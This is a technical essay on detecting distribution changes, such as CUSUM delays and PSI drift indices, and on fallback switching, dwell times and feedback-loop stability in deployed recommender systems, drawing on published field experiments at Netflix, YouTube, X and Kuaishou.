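W rises when an observation is more likely under the post-change distribution than under the pre-change one, and falls when it is less likely, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold. A threshold of log γ guarantees that false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average.

Suppose that 12% of visits to a shop normally end in a purchase, and that this conversion rate falls to 2%. A visit without a purchase adds log(0.98/0.88) = 0.108 to W, and a purchase subtracts log(0.12/0.02) = 1.79. Before the fall, the average step is −0.12, so W stays near zero. Afterwards, it is

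0.02 × log(0.02/0.12) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.88) = 0.070,

and W climbs.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D(f₁‖f₀). Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector with false alarms at least γ observations apart can have a worst-case average delay much below

log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

when γ is large. The worst case covers both when the change happens and what the data looked like before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, credit Lorden with founding this worst-case theory, and his paper also showed that CUSUM attains the bound in the limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. A detector needs log γ nats of evidence before it can stop, and each observation after the change supplies D(f₁‖f₀) nats on average.

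For one false alarm per 10,000 visits, the shop needs 9.21 nats of evidence. Each visit adds an average of 0.070 nats after the change, so the delay is about 132 visits. Prytula uses the same fall in conversion but prints a divergence of 0.32, which would suggest a delay of 29 visits. The 0.32 figure comes from calculating the reverse divergence, D(f₀‖f₁), and adding a term that should be subtracted. The correct reverse divergence is about 0.12, and it measures how fast evidence against a change builds up while conversion is still normal.

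The figure of 132 is approximate, because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. A threshold of 9.21 is cautious in this example, since false alarms would be roughly 160,000 visits apart, with an average delay of about 126 visits. Lowering the threshold to about 6.5 cuts the average delay to just under 90 visits but raises false alarms to roughly one per 10,000 visits. Halme and Koivunen note that operators can find such a threshold by simulation.

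Smaller changes are much harder to notice. If conversion falls from 12% to 10%, each visit supplies only 0.0020 nats of evidence, so gathering the same amount takes 35 times as many visits. A detector designed for a large fall may also miss a moderate one. If conversion drops to 7%, the average step of a detector designed for a fall to 2% is still negative, so W stays low. An operator can run several detectors for falls of different sizes, but this causes more false alarms.

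Monitoring many categories at once raises the same problem. With 1,000 product categories and one false alarm per 10,000 observations in each, a false alarm occurs somewhere about every ten rounds. Restoring the original overall rate requires γ = 10 million observations between false alarms in each category, which raises the approximate detection delay from 132 to 231 observations.

The theory also assumes independent observations and a known distribution before the change. Shops are quiet on Mondays and busy on holidays, so a detector that compares each day with the yearly average will flag an ordinary Monday as a change.

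### Comparing score distributions at Indeed

Purchases are rare and arrive late, so some operators monitor the model's scores instead. Chen, Jain and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, describe how the job site Indeed does this when it retrains a model. The usual measure is the population stability index, which sorts scores into bins and compares the share p in each bin before with the share q after:

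PSI = the sum over bins of (p − q)(log p − log q).

This is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 10% means no change, 10% to 25% means a slight change that someone should investigate, and more than 25% means a significant change that calls for retraining.

These thresholds are arbitrary, as the shop example shows. With two bins, purchase and no purchase, the fall from 12% to 2% gives a PSI of 0.19. That counts as a slight change under the rule of thumb, even though the shop has lost five sixths of its sales.

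Chen and colleagues object instead that PSI treats every bin separately. A score that moves into the next bin counts as much as one that moves across the whole range, so PSI can react to harmless noise. Their cumulative version replaces each bin's share with the total for that bin and its neighbours. In simulations, PSI flagged a shift of 0.005 with noise of 0.03 every time, while the cumulative version never did. Both always flagged a shift of 0.02, but the cumulative version almost never flagged one of 0.015 unless the noise was high. Its advantage therefore depends on whether a shift of that size matters.

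Chen and colleagues also applied the indices to models that chose jobs for millions of emails. One series of retrained models had sudden jumps in the average predicted application rate. The transitions were smoother in another series, for which they changed the calibration and the training data split.

| Transition | PSI, original series | Cumulative index, original series | PSI, changed series | Cumulative index, changed series |
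|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second model | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Second to third | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Third to fourth | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Fourth to fifth | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

Both indices show the same two large jumps. The rule of thumb would not have flagged them, since every PSI is below 10%. The more useful change may therefore be the thresholds, which Chen and colleagues set at the 90th and 99th percentiles of past values.

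Before a retrained model goes live, Indeed's system sends it requests from the past 14 days that the current model has already answered. It collects scores for 100,000 pairs of jobs and job seekers, calculates the cumulative index, and repeats this 30 times. The average determines whether the new model replaces the current one, and serious anomalies trigger an alert.

Both models score the same requests, so this check isolates the effect of retraining and may miss a change in the job seekers themselves. Comparing this month's requests with last month's would reveal a new mix of users. But neither comparison detects users whose features are the same but who now respond differently, because their scores don't change. The operator can detect that shift only by monitoring outcomes, with the delays that Lorden's bound implies.

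### A fallback that suits the new conditions

After an alarm, many systems switch to a fallback, a simpler policy that the operator trusts. Prytula lists several, including the last version known to work, the fixed ranking rule with the best past results, and a ranking by business rules such as revenue per impression. Trust in all of them is based on experience under the old conditions.

The pole example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the main policy is u = −1.5x and the fallback is the gentler u = −1.28x, which also stabilises the original pole. A payload then raises the coefficient from 2 to 2.6. The tilt now grows by 10% per step under the main policy, and a monitor correctly raises an alarm. But switching to the fallback makes the tilt grow faster, by 32% per step. A fallback of u = −2x would have worked, since it gives x_next = 0.6x.

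The switch must also come in time. With the limited motor from earlier, no policy can bring this heavier pole upright from a tilt of 0.625 or more. Starting from 0.1 under the main policy, the tilt is 0.61 after 19 steps and 0.67 after 20, so a detector that needs 20 observations is too slow, however good the fallback is. Similarly, no later ranking in a recommender system can win back users who have left for good.

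A theorem stated by Prytula is not true in general. It says that if conditions change slowly, the best fixed rule earns nearly as much as whichever rule is best at the time earns in the worst period. A counterexample has twelve seasonal rankings, one for each month. Each ranking's daily earnings rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the month before its own, stay at 1 during its month, fall steadily to 0 over the month after, and stay at 0 for the rest of the year. Some ranking always earns 1, and no ranking's daily earnings change by more than about 0.03 from one day to the next, but any one ranking averages just 1/6 per day over the year.

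In Prytula's simulation of a shop, the best ranking rule's conversion rate fell from 12% to 2% while another's rose to 15%. The monitor switched to the fallback after an average of 35 episodes. This figure isn't comparable with the 132 visits above because the monitor tracked a noisy profit measure and used different settings. The average reward was about 1.2 before the change, 0.5 under the fallback and 0.8 once the learning policy had adapted.

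The fallback limited the loss but delayed the recovery, because the monitor kept it in place for 100 episodes, during which the learning policy received no data. An operator could instead keep sending the learning policy a small share of the traffic. Another risk is that if the detector starts a new running average when the learning policy returns, it may use the policy's poor results as its baseline and raise no alarm.

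### Switching too often

Repeatedly switching between two policies can make a system unstable even if both policies suit the conditions, as with the two alternating environments in the earlier example. Suppose policy A produces the first closed loop from that example, which sends the state (y, z) to (1.5z, 0.5y), and policy B produces the second, which sends it to (0.5z, 1.5y).

The remedy is a minimum time between switches, which control engineers call a dwell time. Give each policy its own Lyapunov function, V_A and V_B, and suppose that

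- each function falls to at most r times its value at every step under its own policy, with r below 1; and
- neither function is ever more than μ times the other.

At a switch, the relevant function changes from one to the other and may jump by a factor of μ. Over the next τ steps it shrinks by at least r^τ. It is therefore lower at each switch than at the previous one if

μ r^τ < 1, or τ > log μ / log(1/r).

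In the example, V_A = y² + 3z² and V_B = 3y² + z² both fall to three quarters of their value at each step, and neither exceeds three times the other. With r = 0.75 and μ = 3, the dwell time must be more than 3.8 steps. Waiting at least four steps between switches guarantees stability, since 3 × 0.75⁴ = 0.95, which is below 1. A minimum of three steps is not enough, because switching every three steps can multiply the state by 1.27 over six steps.

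A fallback has to take over at once in an emergency, so the rule can require a dwell time only before the switch back to the main policy. A round trip from the main policy to the fallback and back involves two jumps, so it is safe if μ² r^τ < 1, where τ now counts the steps of the whole round trip. Here eight steps are enough (9 × 0.75⁸ = 0.90), so the system may switch to the fallback at any moment if it then stays there for at least eight steps. If a single V falls under both policies, no wait is needed.

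Prytula's monitor has a similar asymmetry. It switches to the fallback after five warnings in a row and then stays with it for 100 episodes. Both numbers are adjustable settings, though, and Prytula does not derive them from r and μ.

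## Which assumptions hold in a deployed recommender system?

Calculating a dwell time for a real platform would first require a Lyapunov function for its users under each ranking policy. Finding these functions requires most of the assumptions in the earlier proofs. The table compares the pole with a large platform on each assumption.

| Assumption | The pole | A large platform |
|---|---|---|
| The state is observed | A sensor measures the tilt | Partly: logs record clicks and follows, but not tastes or opinions |
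| The dynamics are known, or their error is bounded | The coefficient lies in a known range | Experiments give average effects, but no bound for individual users |
| There is an agreed equilibrium | Upright | No |
| The response to the policy is smooth | Yes | Not for one user's list, but possibly for totals over many users |
| Drift is bounded | An engineer knows the heaviest payload | Past drift can be measured, but nothing limits future drift |
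| The dimension is small enough to verify | One variable | Only for small loops inside the platform |

### What production systems run

Large recommenders usually work in stages. The short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores these for the user, and sends the 10 to 20 best to the phone. Netflix chooses and orders the rows of a homepage, then orders the titles within each row, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). De Pasquale and colleagues describe the two-tower model as the standard design for narrowing down the catalogue. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, another turns the item into a list of the same length, and the score measures how similar the lists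 are. Such a model can predict how a user will respond to an item without representing how the item will change the user.

Reinforcement learning could take later effects into account. It is no longer largely experimental for short video, although De Pasquale and colleagues write that these methods "remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed in production systems". *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that ran on the Kwai live-streaming feed for over 20 million users in 2024, and then on the Kuaishou short-video feed for 20% of users. On the Kuaishou feed, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a one-step-ahead policy on a video platform with 40 million users. Under the reinforcement-learning policy,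 users watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%.

Kuaishou has also tried replacing the stages with a single generative model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test on 5% of traffic in which this model, with a reward model selecting among its outputs, raised time in the app by 0.54% on the main service and 1.24% on a lighter version. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports further gains of 0.467% and 0.741% from a second version that adds reinforcement learning from both a reward model and real user feedback. The second version also has a new architecture, so these gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

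Most of these cases come from one company, so "not yet widely deployed" may still be right for the industry as a whole. Other platforms pursue long-term goals by predicting them. Pinterest, for example, trained a model to predict whether users would return to items they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users per group.

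All these tests compare average outcomes over days or months, so they don't establish stability. A search of research papers from 2024 onwards found no deployed recommender with a published Lyapunov or contraction guarantee. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

### What field experiments have measured

Several recent experiments changed people's recommendations at random and measured the effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Yu, Haroon and colleagues played news videos in a background tab so that YouTube would add them to the user's history (*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption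 and diversity on YouTube*, 2024). Liu, Hu and colleagues manipulated recommendations on a custom-built video site (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). People watched for 23 minutes on average on that site, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

| Experiment | Users | Length | Change | Main effect |
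|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | 8.6 million | 60 days, 2025 | Current Netflix recommender instead of a frozen one | Viewing time up 0.37% |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 | 8 days, 2022, plus 8 weeks of follow-up | At most one boosted video per user | Late-night use up 14.75%, total use up 2.18% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,188 | 4 weeks, 2022–23 | News added to the viewing history for two weeks | Share of news in videos watched up 16 points, no change in attitudes |
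| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Gap in warmth towards own and opposing party down 1.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | On: policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; off: no comparable effect |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | One session | Filter-bubble recommendations | Limited effect on polarisation |

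These results suggest that recommendations change what people watch much more easily than what they think. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the share of news rose to several times its earlier level, while political attitudes did not measurably change. The opinion model from the earlier section doesn't distinguish between what users watch and what they think, so a user who keeps seeing the same stance ends up holding it.

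Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a long-run effect, since users adjust to platform changes within about three months. They compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees found in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which re-ranked X for about a week. If each exposure moved people a small fixed fraction of the way towards their feed, months should have a much larger effect than a week. The comparison is loose because the two studies changed feeds in different ways and Stray and colleagues' extension did not work on phones. Still, the results fit better with models like that of Chee and colleagues, where a pull towards an inherent profile limits how far a user moves. None of these experiments estimated the parameters of such a model.

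In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, more accurate recommenders narrowed users' interests faster. The Netflix experiment counts against this prediction, since two months of improvements led users to play 1.2% more distinct titles. The sum of squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, with little change for the least popular ones. But the experiment compares two versions of a mature recommender, not either version with no recommender. It was also short compared with the years over which tastes may change, and all its authors worked at Netflix.

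### A push to the closed loop

The experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed comes close to a common engineering test, in which engineers give a closed loop a small push and record how it returns. The platform had asked celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For users in the treatment group, it slightly raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped once one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. A typical feed contains 400 videos a day, so the boost altered at most one recommendation in 3,200 over the eight days.

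Late-night use went up instead of down, and in the eighth week after the campaign it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable. On average, total use seems to return to the control group's level after a push, but over months rather than days, and the average can hide individual users whose use never does. The share of gaming videos among recommendations was about 3.9% higher than in the control group both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks, so the mix of recommended videos had not returned to the control group's.

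Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender's estimate of users' interest in celebrities had been too low, and that responses to the reminders raised it. That would explain why the effect outlasted the boost. However, they infer this change from users' feeds and behaviour rather than from the model itself. Gaming videos gained more than celebrity entertainment, which rose by only 1.5% during the campaign. The platform takes the time of day into account, so some of the change in the mix of videos could be due to people staying up later. The estimated effect on users who saw a reminder because of the boost, a 93% rise in late-night use, is also surprisingly large, so a replication would be valuable.

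### The state and the error bound

Platforms log behaviour in great detail, but they can observe user happiness and content quality only through proxies such as clicks and ratings (Krauth, 2022, *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*). Engineers routinely estimate a hidden state from sensor readings, but they need a model of how the readings depend on the state. If Luo and colleagues are right, the platform's estimate of users' interest in celebrities was wrong and would have stayed wrong, because the platform rarely showed the videos that could have corrected it.

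Models can also leave out part of the state. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on shifted policy views, while switching it off didn't shift them back. They point to the accounts people follow as an explanation. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. People keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so those accounts' posts still appear in the chronological feed. A model of this loop therefore needs to include both the user's opinion and the list of followed accounts in its state. X can observe that list, but the opinion models described earlier don't include it. The evidence for the asymmetry is indirect, though, because the two effects come from different groups of users, and nobody in the experiment switched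 the algorithm on and then off again.

Field experiments also don't supply the error bound that a certificate needs. The margin argument depends on the largest error at any state, but experiments estimate average effects. An average effect of zero could mean that nobody changed, or that half the users moved one way and half the other. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't limit the largest error. Experiments could still help rule out models whose average predictions are wrong.

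### Target, smoothness, drift and size

Platforms mostly try to maximise quantities rather than reach a particular state. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls time in the app the most important metric, and Netflix uses signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members will stay. These goals don't define a state in which users' tastes should settle. Different goals can also conflict. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings that reduced polarisation, but users reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook. Someone has to decide which of these changes matter before calling any resulting state the target.

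A small change in scores either leaves a sorted list as it is or reorders it, and a reordering can strongly affect what a user watches. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the probability that they watch it. Total exposure across many users can still respond smoothly, because different users' lists change at different scores. The boost in the short-video experiment added a reminder to the feeds of about 16% of users, and a slightly larger boost would probably have reached slightly more. So a smooth response is a reasonable assumption for total exposure, but not for what happens to one user.

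Drift comes from changes in the catalogue, changes in users and engineers' updates to the recommender. Titles enter and leave Netflix so often that Aridor and colleagues could not classify the titles in their experiment by their popularity before it. Netflix also updated the recommender throughout the experiment. Keeping a control group on a frozen version makes it possible to measure the effect of such updates, since everything else changes for both groups alike. But this only measures the effect of past updates, and a future update or a sudden hit could have a larger one.

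The system's size is the clearest obstacle to a formal proof. De Pasquale and colleagues say older recommendation models typically use 20 to 100 factors per user, while the stability proofs described earlier covered systems with up to eight state variables. At 22 boxes per variable, as in the earlier example, 20 variables would require about 7 × 10²⁶ boxes. This count is for one user, and users also affect one another through the shared model.

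### Monitoring the feedback Jacobian

Even without a proof of stability, a platform could try to measure how close its feedback loop is to instability. *Performative Stability Controller for Agent-Facing Recommendation Systems* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, proposes this as part of a larger design.

If a few quantities describe the loop, the Jacobian is the matrix of how a small change in each affects all of them one step later. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which small deviations can grow or shrink per step. Small deviations from the equilibrium die out if the spectral radius is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1. It is 0.5 for the pole under u = −1.5x and |s| for the retraining example θ_next = 1 + sθ.

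Yu and colleagues measured two entries of such a matrix on YouTube. A 1% rise in the share of news among recommended videos led to a 0.16% rise in its share of videos watched the next day. In the other direction, the effect was only 0.02%. Let n and w be the deviations of the recommended and watched shares from their usual levels, and suppose that a fraction a of each deviation persists to the next day by itself:

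n_next = an + 0.02w, w_next = 0.16n + aw.

The spectral radius is a + √(0.02 × 0.16), or about a + 0.057.

| Persistence a | Spectral radius | Behaviour of a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | Almost gone within two days |
| 0.9 | 0.957 | Halves in about 16 days, compared with 7 without feedback |
| 0.95 | 1.007 | Grows |

Weak feedback can therefore destabilise a loop with a long memory. The values of a used here are invented, but YouTube's memory seems long. News made up 7.9% of recommendations before the intervention, 16.4% during it, and 19.0% in the week after the extension stopped playing news videos. A platform that measured only the two feedback effects would miss this persistence.

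The disclosure proposes to estimate the effect of the recommendations by comparing users who receive the current recommendations with users who receive a baseline version. The system trains a predictor on each group's data and measures how far the predictions differ. If the estimated spectral radius indicates instability, a controller makes smaller policy updates and applies other corrections, such as added diversity. As in the earlier retraining example, smaller updates can stop swings that keep widening, but they can't stabilise a loop with an eigenvalue above 1. The abstract reports no results from testing the method.

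A Jacobian describes small deviations around one operating point, and the loop may change from week to week. The state can then grow even if each week's loop would be stable on its own, as it does in the earlier example when two environments, each with a spectral radius of 0.87, alternate. The baseline group also isn't fully separate, because creators respond to what the other group watches and both groups share the catalogue. One boosted video affected late-night use for at least eight weeks, so a comparison over a few days could miss most of the feedback.

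With a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries, so in practice a platform would have to track a few summary quantities instead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) does this for a simulated network, using average satisfaction, the density of connections and their clustering. The largest eigenvalue has magnitude 0.87, which is below 1, so the simulated loop is locally stable with its default settings. The simulation's equations are known, but a real platform would have to estimate every entry from noisy data. A rising estimate of the eigenvalue's magnitude could be a useful warning of instability, but an estimate below 1 would not guarantee stability.

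### Small loops inside a platform

The case for using stability theory on a platform is much stronger for loops that control one measured quantity. Take budget pacing, which spreads an advertiser's spending over the day. Suppose an advertiser wants to spend $100 an hour, and the platform multiplies all of its bids by a number m. Spending rises with m, but the rate depends on competition. If past auctions show that raising m by 1 adds between $50 and $150 an hour, the platform can use the rule

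m_next = m + 0.01 × (100 − spending in the last hour).

Let m* be the multiplier that would spend exactly $100. Each update multiplies the error m − m* by a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so |m − m*| is a Lyapunov function that at least halves every hour. If changes in competition move m* by at most d an hour, the error is at most 2d in the long run, the same bound as for the pole under disturbances.

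The assumptions are realistic here. The platform knows exactly how much it has spent, the advertiser sets the target, and there is one state variable. Spending sums over many auctions, so it responds fairly smoothly to m even though each auction is won or lost. Past auctions give a range for this response, although an unusual day could fall outside it. The platform could even learn the step size of 0.01 from data, because any positive step below 0.0133 shrinks the error for every response in that range. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as an advantage of learning only a controller's settings, since the closed loop keeps the guarantees that come from the controller's structure.

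Exposure control can work the same way. De Pasquale and colleagues define a group's exposure as the total visibility of the positions its items occupy, where visibility is, for example, the probability that a user looks at a position. An efficient calculation then finds a random mix of rankings that gives each group its minimum exposure on average. A platform could also use feedback, raising a group's item scores when its measured exposure is below target and lowering them when it is above. As with pacing, the platform would need a range for how strongly exposure responds to the scores.

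The sleep-reminder campaign is a documented example of a very simple exposure rule on a deployed platform. The rule's state was whether a user had already received a reminder, its target was one reminder, and the boost switched off when the user reached that target. The rule increased exposure as intended, and exposure could not grow without limit. But late-night use also increased, and no certificate for the exposure rule could have ruled this out because late-night use was outside the exposure loop. The platform could detect the increase only because it had kept a control group, and two months of follow-up showed how long the increase lasted.
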